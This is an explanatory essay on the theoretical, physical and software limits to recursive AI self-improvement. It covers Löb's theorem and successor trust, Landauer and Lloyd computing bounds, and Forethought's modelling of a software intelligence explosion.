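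John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, had a different notion of complexity. By "complication", he meant "the potentiality to do things" (recounted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He believed that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. The complexity of successive machines could grow without limit in von Neumann's sense while barely growing in Mahoney's.

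Mahoney's bound does place some limit on what self-improving programs can learn when it is combined with a theorem Shane Legg proved in 2006. A program that can learn to predict every computable sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more. If a closed line of programs starts with a billion bits, each program in it, even the 10^100th, will fail to learn some sequence only slightly more complex than a billion bits. But these are worst cases, and a system could fail on all of them and still surpass people at every task people care about.

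The bound also applies only to a program that receives no outside input. A terabyte of measurements can add as many as eight trillion bits, compared with the 332 from all those generations of closed self-improvement. Real AI systems train on data, run experiments and talk to people, so Mahoney's bound does not apply to them in the form he proved.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its goal and the known properties of its environment. While one part of the program works on ordinary problems, another searches through possible proofs. The machine changes its code only when it finds a proof that switching now has a higher expected value than keeping the present code and continuing to search.

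The design is clever because it compares each rewrite with continuing to search. A local improvement could block a better one that the machine would have found a little later. Since the proof has to account for that possibility, Schmidhuber could show that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms.

The rewrites end when the machine can't prove that any further change would be an improvement. This is a definite fixed point, but where it lies depends on the machine's axioms. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and "this rewrite would help" may be one of them. A machine might easily prove that a new sorting routine is faster than the old one. It would need axioms about how the world works, which nobody knows how to write down, to prove that a new way of choosing research problems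 is better. It also has no general way to tell whether it has already made its last provable improvement, so it may search forever without making another change.

The computation needed to search for proofs would probably stop the machine much sooner. Yampolskiy classes Gödel machines with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems people actually build test their changes instead of proving that they help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code around a language model and judges its changes by benchmark scores, so its fixed point depends on the benchmark.

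### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A self-improving machine that relies on proof has another problem. Suppose it acts only on what it can prove from a set of axioms T, and is considering a faster successor that works the same way. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, because it would have to do the successor's reasoning itself. Instead, it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves from T is true. Since both machines use T, the first machine must prove from T that T is sound.

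The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. Under his theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P itself. A system that could prove such a guarantee for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Any system that can handle ordinary arithmetic contains a sentence like this.
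2. Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, because it can check the proof. Putting these together, T proves P. This reasoning can itself be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Joining this to the previous step, T proves "if T proves S, then P".
4. That last statement is equivalent to S, so T has proved S. It follows, as in step 2, that T proves P.

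A machine can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and build T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way. A machine that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 replacements the machine uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its successor to use. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows 1,000 replacements, but the process still ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

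Researchers have proposed several ways round it. Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound theories, each proving the next one consistent, so the axioms can be weakened indefinitely if they are chosen carefully. The construction is rather artificial, though, and each theory is still weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed keeping the same axioms and weakening the guarantee instead. Their machine works with an unspecified number κ and accepts that what its successor proves safe for κ steps is safe for at least κ − 1.

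Another approach replaces certainty with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, to within an arbitrarily small error. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a computable method, called logical induction, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They proved that, in a precise sense, the method comes to treat its own later estimates as reliable.

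A machine can also trust its later self too much. In the procrastination paradox, a machine has to make a change at some point and can prove that its later self will make it, so it has no reason to act now. Each later self reasons the same way, and the change never happens. Yampolskiy lists this paradox and Löb's theorem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement.

Löb's theorem limits which successors a machine can prove trustworthy, not how capable they can be, so it is better described as an obstacle to certified self-improvement. Human engineers have never proved that their own reasoning is sound, yet they build more capable systems anyway. A machine that accepted the same risk could do likewise, but it would have no guarantee that its successors kept its goals.

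### Can a machine recognise an improvement?

By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can test every program for whether it plays perfect chess. For any program X, we can write a new program that first runs X and then, if X finishes, plays perfect chess. The new program plays perfect chess exactly when X finishes, so a tester that worked on every program could also be used to tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

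Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a system searching through arbitrary programs could not test whether one of them is very intelligent. This is true of a test that must always give the right answer, but a self-improving system can use a weaker test. It can accept only the programs it can show to be better, even if that means rejecting some good ones. It can also set a time limit. For example, a computer can run a program for an hour and check whether it answers 900 of 1,000 given questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues set such a limit by letting their self-improving program simulate a candidate for only a fixed number of steps before judging it.

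With these shortcuts, a program that behaves well for a million steps may still fail on the next one, and a system that rejects every improvement it can't confirm may stop below the level it could have reached. Rice's theorem does not show how often either would happen. Yampolskiy accepts that a system can avoid the theorem by designing its successors for a specific goal instead of picking them arbitrarily.

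He then raises two practical difficulties that seem more serious. One is that improvements usually involve trade-offs, as when one program is better at chess and another at poker. The other is that a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he calls an unsolved problem. Either difficulty could stop self-improvement, but neither is a proven limit.

### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

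Yampolskiy also offers a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program R₁ cannot solve problems of some difficulty X. If R₁ could modify itself into a program that solves them, the modification would count as part of R₁'s solution. R₁ could then have solved them all along, which contradicts the assumption. In his words, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent".

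The argument uses "can solve" to mean both solving a problem eventually, by any route, and solving it within a time limit. Suppose that R₁ would need a century to solve a problem directly, but could spend a year writing a successor that solves it in a day. In the first sense, R₁ can already solve the problem, and so can its successor. In the second sense, with a limit of one week, only the successor can. Neither sense leads to a contradiction. The proof rules out self-improvement only in the first sense, but most of what people hope or fear from self-improvement depends on the second.

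The argument would also imply, falsely, that anyone who can write a chess program that beats the world champion must already play better chess than the champion.

Yampolskiy also objects that a system would need all its memory to model itself and so would have nowhere to record the result. Computability theory offers a way round this. Under a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938, a program can obtain a full description of its own code and compute with it. The simplest examples are quines, short programs that print their own code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own operation for a fixed number of steps, evaluates the outcome and modifies its code. In general, however, such a simulation is no faster than running the program itself, so Yampolskiy is right that a system cannot always know what it will think before thinking it.

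Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of this kind can reach any other source code through a finite series of modifications, so in their idealised model no starting point permanently prevents the system from reaching a better design. They prove only that a path exists, and a system that judges each step by its own tests might never take it. They conjecture that self-improvement can continue unaided only if the seed system can simulate itself in this way, and they find no evidence that current language models can fully do so.

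### Staying in one computational class

Chen and colleagues highlight a more recent result from *The Computational Boundary of Inference* (Lu, 2026), that a system which modifies only itself can never leave its computational class. Lu considers a system that can query some resource A, such as a database or another program. The system's class is the set of all yes-or-no problems that a program with access to A could decide correctly for every input, however long it took.

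Lu proves that self-revision adds nothing to this class. A single fixed program could simulate the whole process, including every change the system makes to its code, its tests and its method of improvement, and then run the final version. So this program can decide anything the self-revising system can. The number of revisions makes no difference, nor does the number of levels at which the system improves its own improver. In particular, no such system can solve the halting problem for programs that use A, which is to decide whether any given one will ever finish.

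A system can eventually answer more questions correctly if it is allowed to keep changing its answers. For example, to guess whether a program will finish, it can run the program, answer "no" at first, and switch to "yes" if the program finishes. The answer is eventually right for every program, and it changes at most once. But there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final, so the system can't safely act on a "no" without further proof.

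Lu shows that any fixed, finite amount of information, including everything a system learned in training, does not raise the system's class either, because a programmer could have written the same information into the code. To reach a higher class, a system would need continuing access to a resource that answers questions no program in its present class could answer. By contrast, a single hard drive of measurements is enough to overcome Mahoney's bound.

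Chen and colleagues interpret the result as ruling out, under Lu's assumptions, the qualitative jump in capability that many accounts of recursive self-improvement take for granted. Capability can still rise enormously within one class, since a home computer with unlimited memory and time belongs to the same class as a superintelligence that runs on ordinary hardware. Lu writes that his theorem puts no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement. In one of his examples, an agent keeps adding solved cases to a table and uses a slower method for the rest. The range of questions it can quickly answer grows forever, though the agent stays in the same class.

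He also tested self-revision within a fixed class in small simulations, in which a program rewrote its own method of choosing what to ask a teacher. The program recovered after the mix of tasks changed, but a simple fixed rule scored slightly higher (0.532 against 0.497) and examined only 768 samples per trial, compared with the program's 49,920. The simulations therefore show improvement within a class, but they don't show that self-revision was a good way to achieve it.

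*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines Lu's theorem with two other limits, one on verifying self-modifying systems and one on the information available to a system that marks its own work. Even this combination, the paper cautions, does not mean that "capability cannot grow". (Hector Zenil's argument that language models cannot improve without limit by training on their own output is about outside information too, and does not depend on computational classes.)

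### What limits a machine that has to finish

AIXI's maximum score and Lu's theorem bound idealised machines whose running time is ignored. Mahoney's bound also assumes that the machine takes in no data. The Gödel machine's stopping point and Löb's theorem could affect a real system only if its designers insisted on proof. None of these results gives a useful numerical limit on the capability of a machine that has a limited budget, learns from the world and accepts some risk of error.

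Such a machine does face some limits on individual tasks. Computer scientists have proved that checkers ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, so no future system, however intelligent, will be able to force a win against a perfect opponent. Any task with a best possible result has such a ceiling, but we can infer little from this about tasks where there is always more to discover.

Computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives wider limits. Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions in practice, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. For example, suppose the best exact method for planning a delivery route takes twice as long for each extra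 stop. A computer a thousand times faster could then handle only about ten more stops in the same time.

This is the clearest case in which theory limits practical capability, though the limit applies to exact answers in the hardest cases. Many real routing problems are easier than the worst ones, and a delivery company would be happy with a route 1% longer than the shortest. There is also no reason to think approximate methods have stopped improving, so a more intelligent system might still get more from the same hardware.

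## How much computing power does physics allow?

Physics dictates that some computing operations require a minimum amount of energy, and the supply of energy is limited. Unlike most results in computability theory, these limits are numerical, so engineers can compare them with existing chips.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. The minimum is k·T·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.87 × 10^−21 joules.

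Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why erasing information produces heat. The laws of physics never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state, so the information in an erased bit must go somewhere. Unless the computer just moves it to another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

In an experiment described in *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025), Bérut and colleagues erased a bit by moving a tiny particle held in laser light, using close to the minimum energy. Reaching the minimum would require the system to stay in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy, according to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026).

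Cooling the computer doesn't help either. At a tenth of room temperature, erasing a bit gives off a tenth of the heat, but even a perfect refrigerator needs nine times as much energy as that heat to move it into a warm room, so the total energy used is the same as at room temperature. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) raises a similar objection to hardware that runs at 0.015 degrees above absolute zero.

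Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote for the research organisation, turns Landauer's limit into a ceiling for AI chips:

1. One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and produces one, so it loses 8 bits. The authors round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.
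3. One joule could therefore pay for about 3 × 10^19 operations.
4. Chips at the time managed about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 OOMs.

The chip figure still holds for 2026 hardware. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre full of its new Vera Rubin systems can perform 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10^12 per joule. With 4-bit numbers it can perform twice as many, but each of those loses only about half as many bits, so the distance to the limit is about 6.6 OOMs either way. (These are the manufacturer's peak rates, and real workloads run slower.)

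The allowance of 10 erasures per operation is less secure. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a compact circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers, with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. Each adder has two outputs, so the circuit has 40 outputs. An ordinary chip overwrites them with each new multiplication and may erase up to 40 bits, whereas Forethought's reasoning would count about 5. That would reduce the headroom by almost 1 OOM, unless the chip could avoid erasing its intermediate results.

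### How far today's technology could go

Nearly all processors use CMOS technology, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch estimated how efficient CMOS could become if engineers optimised it for energy alone.

One estimate starts from Landauer's limit and adds the energy a real chip needs beyond it. A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and CMOS loses nearly all of that energy as heat at each switch. A 4-bit operation takes somewhere between 30 and 3,000 switches. The chip also uses energy to charge the wires between transistors, and the amount depends on the wires' length, their number and the square of the voltage. This energy is hard to reduce because the charge that a given length of wire holds at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007.

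Ho and colleagues drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity and obtained a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations. That is 207 times what NVIDIA's H100 chip could do in 2023. Their results spread about a factor of five either way, so a limit anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would be unsurprising. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin is only slightly closer to the limit. The company's figures work out at 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, against 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100. This comparison slightly understates the improvement, because the Vera Rubin figure is for a whole data centre and the H100 figure is for the chip alone.

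A more pessimistic estimate, in slides from Sandia (2023), an American national laboratory, puts conventional CMOS only about a factor of 10 from its ultimate "low-level" energy limit. This figure leaves out savings from simpler circuits and specialised designs, which may explain part of the difference from the more optimistic estimates. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, also see diminishing returns in the semiconductor industry's roadmaps and cite them in arguing for reversible computing. Frank works for Vaire, which develops reversible chips, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

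Epoch's factor of 200 is about 2.3 orders of magnitude. Roughly 4 more remain before Landauer's limit, and CMOS probably cannot achieve them. Gaining any of them depends on whether a self-improving process can find a replacement for CMOS. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

### Computing without erasing

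Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information, and a computer can work without losing any. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Lloyd describes a gate that avoids this loss by keeping its inputs. It passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Gates like this are enough to carry out any computation.

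But the leftover inputs pile up, and erasing them would use the energy that keeping them saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that they can be cleared by running the program, copying the answer, and then running the program backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. So in principle computation has no minimum energy requirement, and Forethought accepts that reversible computing could raise the limit above 6.5 orders of magnitude.

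In practice, computing without erasing anything takes a lot of memory or a lot of extra work. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) analyse computations made up of a sequence of stages, each computed from the one before. If there are 1,024 stages and room to store every result, a computer can reach the answer and clear the intermediate results in 2,047 steps. With room for only 11 results, it can still avoid erasing anything, but Bennett's method takes 59,049 steps because the computer repeatedly recomputes results it cleared earlier. With room for 10, it can't finish without an erasure.

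Those extra steps also use energy, because a reversible step uses none only if it takes infinitely long. When an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, the most efficient plan is to erase everything. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that when an erasure uses more, the most efficient plan for a long computation is to repeat a block of reversible stages followed by one erasure. In one of their examples, an erasure uses 8 times as much energy as a reversible step, and the computer has room for four results. The best block covers four stages with nine reversible steps and one erasure. Each stage then uses on average as much energy as 4.25 reversible steps, compared with 9 when the computer erases after every stage. The computer saves only about half the energy, even though a reversible step uses so much less than an erasure.

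Slowness may be the bigger obstacle. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a study of design software for reversible circuits, the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed when circuits run this way. A circuit that runs at half speed uses half the energy per operation and a quarter of the power. A data centre with a fixed power supply could therefore do twice as much work, but it would need four times as many circuits. A thousandfold gain would need a million times as many, so the limit would become the supply of chips rather than energy.

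Reversible designs could still save energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit. In ordinary CMOS, erasing a bit means discharging a whole switch, which uses about a million times the theoretical minimum energy, according to *RENESIS*. A reversible circuit can recover some of that energy. The best experimental devices use far less energy than ordinary CMOS. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that dissipated 24 k·T per junction, around 35 times Landauer's minimum for one bit at its operating temperature. The adder handles only 8 bits and has to be kept very cold.

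### Energy from the Earth and the Sun

The other way to get more computing is to use more energy. In Forethought's estimate, data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI chips use about 0.1–0.3%. Raising their share to 10–30% would be a hundredfold increase. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply about 3,000 times. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

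Even the rounded figure implies a huge amount of construction. People use energy at a rate of roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, so a 3,000-fold rise in energy use would take about a third of that sunlight. Farms, forests and the climate also need sunlight, but the authors leave this out because they are looking for a physical limit.

Most of the Sun's light misses the Earth. Forethought estimates that collectors in space could capture a billion times more energy than those on Earth, which adds 9 orders of magnitude. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so the physics is sound, but reaching the estimate would require surrounding the Sun with collectors and building enough chips to use the power. The estimate doesn't include a check of whether the solar system has suitable materials for either job.

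### The bounds of Bremermann and Lloyd

Other bounds are much higher and don't depend on any particular technology. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum mechanics and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10^50, bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but Lloyd reached a similar number with a sounder argument.

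Lloyd used a theorem that a system with average energy E takes at least h/(4E) to change into a clearly different state. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total rate.

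The Sun's entire output would power the erasure of about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second at Landauer's limit. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would perform about 4,000 times as many operations each second.

His bound is so high because it is based on the energy a computer contains, whereas an engineering estimate is based on the energy it uses. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in its mass. To reach the bound, the machine would have to turn all that mass into usable energy and control it perfectly, even though its memory would be a plasma at over half a billion degrees. Lloyd calculates that correcting errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces, even if fewer than one in every ten billion operations went wrong. He writes that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained".

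He also describes a less extreme one-kilogram machine, made of ordinary matter with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, that could perform about 10^40 operations a second. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, well over a hundred times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. To avoid this heat, its operations would have to be almost perfectly reversible, and nobody knows how to build a machine like that that runs at a useful speed.

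### Adding up the headroom

Forethought adds its chip and energy estimates to a figure for better software, which it bases on a comparison with human learning:

| Source of improvement | Rise in effective compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | about 6 OOMs | 18 OOMs |
| Energy captured on Earth | about 5 OOMs | 23 OOMs |
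| The Sun's whole output | about 9 OOMs | 32 OOMs |

The summary of Forethought's companion essay, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives a software figure of about 13 orders of magnitude, which would make the last two totals 24 and 33.

These totals are limits on inputs. They describe what would be available if software, chips and energy were all developed as far as possible, with no war, regulation or shortage of money to interfere. Forethought points out that progress could slow long before then because of diminishing returns or human decisions.

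Physical limits on computing also don't measure how capable the resulting systems would be. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues consider it fairly tractable to forecast how much computing power there will be, but hard to say how it will translate into capabilities. When Jafari and colleagues apply Landauer's and Bremermann's limits to self-improvement, they have to assume a maximum gain in capability per bit processed, because physics gives no value for it.

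The totals are meant as rough estimates. Forethought calls its note "rough" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions, and the companion essay heads its columns of estimates "Numbers are very rough!" The software row alone ranges from 9 to 15 OOMs, which is a factor of a thousand on either side of the midpoint.

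## How far could software improve on fixed hardware?

Software can improve much faster than hardware, because a company can use a better training method on its existing chips without waiting for a new factory. Software here means every source of AI progress except extra computing power, including training methods, data, model designs and the programs that organise a model's work.

Software on fixed hardware must have some limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others. But the number is so large that this argument doesn't show how far away the limit is. Researchers have therefore looked for a known system that learns more efficiently than AI does, and the obvious candidate is the human brain.

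### Comparing AI training with human learning

The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. A person who becomes an expert over thirty years therefore uses about 10^24 operations to do it.

Forethought's February 2025 note on physical limits compares this figure with an estimate for GPT-6, which did not exist yet. Forethought assumed that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which implied a training run of 10^29 operations. Nobody knows whether an operation is as useful in a computer as in a brain, but if it is, AI training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, and software could improve by 5 OOMs just by catching up.

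Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the same comparison six months later in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with an AI system that can fully automate AI research and assumed that training it would take 10^28 operations. That would make it 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and they widened this estimate to a range of 2 to 6.

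The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, so they added guesses for how far software could go beyond it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
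| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The largest entry comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper (Chinchilla) on how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. By its rule, a model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role. If each second of life counts as one data point, a person gets about 10^9 by the age of thirty, roughly two million times fewer than the rule calls for. A detailed calculation suggests that a better-balanced system could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. However, the brain may not follow the Chinchilla rule, and a second of vision surely carries more information than one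 word.

Some of the other entries have a little arithmetic behind them. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a human lifetime of learning would add about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. The entry for a better learning algorithm has much less support. Evolution searches blindly and has left other parts of the body badly designed, such as a nerve that runs down a giraffe's neck and back up, so the brain's learning algorithm may be badly designed too, but this gives no reason to prefer a factor of 30 to a factor of 3,000.

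Multiplying the low guesses together gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16, with a midpoint of 11.

The February note used an earlier version of the guesses, which ranged from 4 to 12 OOMs. Adding the note's gap of 5 OOMs gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. The later midpoint is 2 OOMs lower, 1 because the training run is smaller and 1 because the top of the range is lower. The two estimates share an author and a method, so their similarity doesn't independently support either one.

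An order of magnitude (OOM) of improvement here means getting a system as capable as one trained by today's methods with ten times the computing power. It doesn't mean that the computing power needed to train today's system could be cut tenfold, ten or more times in a row. Davidson and Houlden think there could be much less room for such cuts, since no method could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 needs to produce a single word.

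### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulated software progress after AI takes over all the research, to estimate how much of this distance a self-improving process would cover and how quickly. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays constant from then on.

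The model extends Jones's law of idea production, with software S as the technology:

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1 − β)

R = (b·L)^α·(c·C)^(1 − α)

L = d·S

Research input R combines cognitive labour L with the computing power C available for experiments, and α is labour's share. Because AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software. The constants a, b, c and d set the units and the starting speed.

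With C fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Each doubling of S therefore changes the time that the next doubling takes by a factor of 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden write p for λα, which measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and r for λα/β, the returns to software R&D. The factor then becomes

2^(p·(1/r − 1))

Their median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. At these values each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before.

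If r stayed at 1.2, software would become infinitely good at a finite date. To prevent this, the modellers subtract a constant amount from r at every doubling, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. After half the doublings, r is half its original value. The simulation repeats four lines of code for each doubling. They double the software level, add the doubling time to the clock, calculate the next doubling time, and lower r.

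### Where the starting value of r comes from

The median of 1.2 is the result of several adjustments to a measured number:

1. Epoch's data on image recognition show training efficiency doubling about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.
2. More efficient training also allows more capable models, which Davidson and Houlden judge to be worth as much again. This doubles r to 2.8.
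3. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, raise it to 4.
4. Experiments would no longer get more computing power each year, which lowers it to 3.
5. New, larger generations of hardware would no longer bring easy improvements with them, which lowers it to 1.7.
6. Researchers will use up some of the easy improvements before AI takes over, which lowers it to 1.2.

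Only the first number is a direct measurement, and it comes from image recognition rather than language models. Leaving out just the second step would put r below 1, so progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r from efficiency in running models alone and got a value between 1 and 2, but that estimate doesn't include the downward adjustments in steps 4 to 6.

The starting speed-up is similarly uncertain. Surveys of AI researchers gave 10 to 28 times the recent pace, and the economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the improvements.

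### A worked example

Suppose the ceiling is 10 OOMs away, which is about 33 doublings. Software has recently doubled every three months in the model, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the process goes as follows:

| Doublings completed | r | Time elapsed | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 11 days |
| 6 | 0.98 | 2 months | 10 days |
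| 16 | 0.62 | 6 months | 17 days |
| 22 | 0.40 | 11 months | 53 days |
| 28 | 0.18 | 4 years | 2.8 years |
| 30 | 0.11 | 14 years | 24 years |
| 32 | 0.04 | 172 years | about 1,900 years |

Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, after 33 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 5.5 doublings. By then software is about 45 times as good as at the start, but progress has sped up only from 8 times the recent pace to 9. Most of the improvement comes later, while progress is slowing. After a year, software has doubled about 22.5 times in total, a rise of 6.8 orders of magnitude.

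The process takes about 2,000 years to reach its ceiling. For practical purposes it levels off earlier, so people could say progress had stopped when the ceiling was still 10 to 100 times higher.

A larger initial speed-up shortens every entry in the two time columns by the same factor and leaves the rest of the table alone. The value of r has a more complicated effect:

| Starting r | Doublings before acceleration ends | Fastest pace (recent pace = 1) | Rise after 1 year | Rise after 5 years |
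|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 3.3 OOMs | 4.9 OOMs |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 9 | 6.8 OOMs | 8.5 OOMs |
| 2.4 | 19.25 | 38 | 10 OOMs | 10 OOMs |

The process reaches the ceiling in about nine months when r starts at 2.4, but is only halfway there after five years when r starts at 0.6. All three rows have the same ceiling, and all three starting values fall within Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6.

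The example counts a doubling of effective compute as one doubling of software. In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden instead count one doubling whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies of the AI would, and they think a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two of these. In their unit, 10 OOMs would be about 66 doublings, and progress would accelerate for the first 11. That is still one-sixth of the way to the ceiling, because the fraction, 1 − 1/r, depends only on the starting value of r.

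### The rule for lowering r

The steady decline in r is a modelling choice that is not based on data. Davidson and Houlden say it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of its limits, or they might collapse much earlier, for example because further progress needs enormous experiments.

This choice can matter as much as r itself. If r in the example stays at 1.2 for the first 30 doublings, those doublings take about 7 months, compared with 14 years under the steady decline. If r instead falls twice as fast, it reaches zero after 5 OOMs and progress ends there, even though software 100,000 times better is still possible. Choosing the steady decline therefore sets the pace of progress and also means assuming that researchers can keep finding improvements all the way to the ceiling.

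*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* also predicts that returns will fall as software approaches the theoretical limit of its hardware, but suggests that they could stay high for a while if current systems are far from that limit. No historical case closely resembles AI improving its own software on fixed hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms from across computing. Over several decades, nearly half the families of algorithms hardly improved on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. AI software has clearly been in the fast group, but the study shows that stagnation is also common.

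### Results of the simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly chosen inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation). They drew the starting speed-up from between 2 and 32, r from between 0.4 and 3.6, and p from between 0.15 and 0.6, all uniformly on a log scale. The distance to the ceiling ranged uniformly from 6 to 16 years of progress. They measure it in years because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a year of progress is 1 OOM.

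| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
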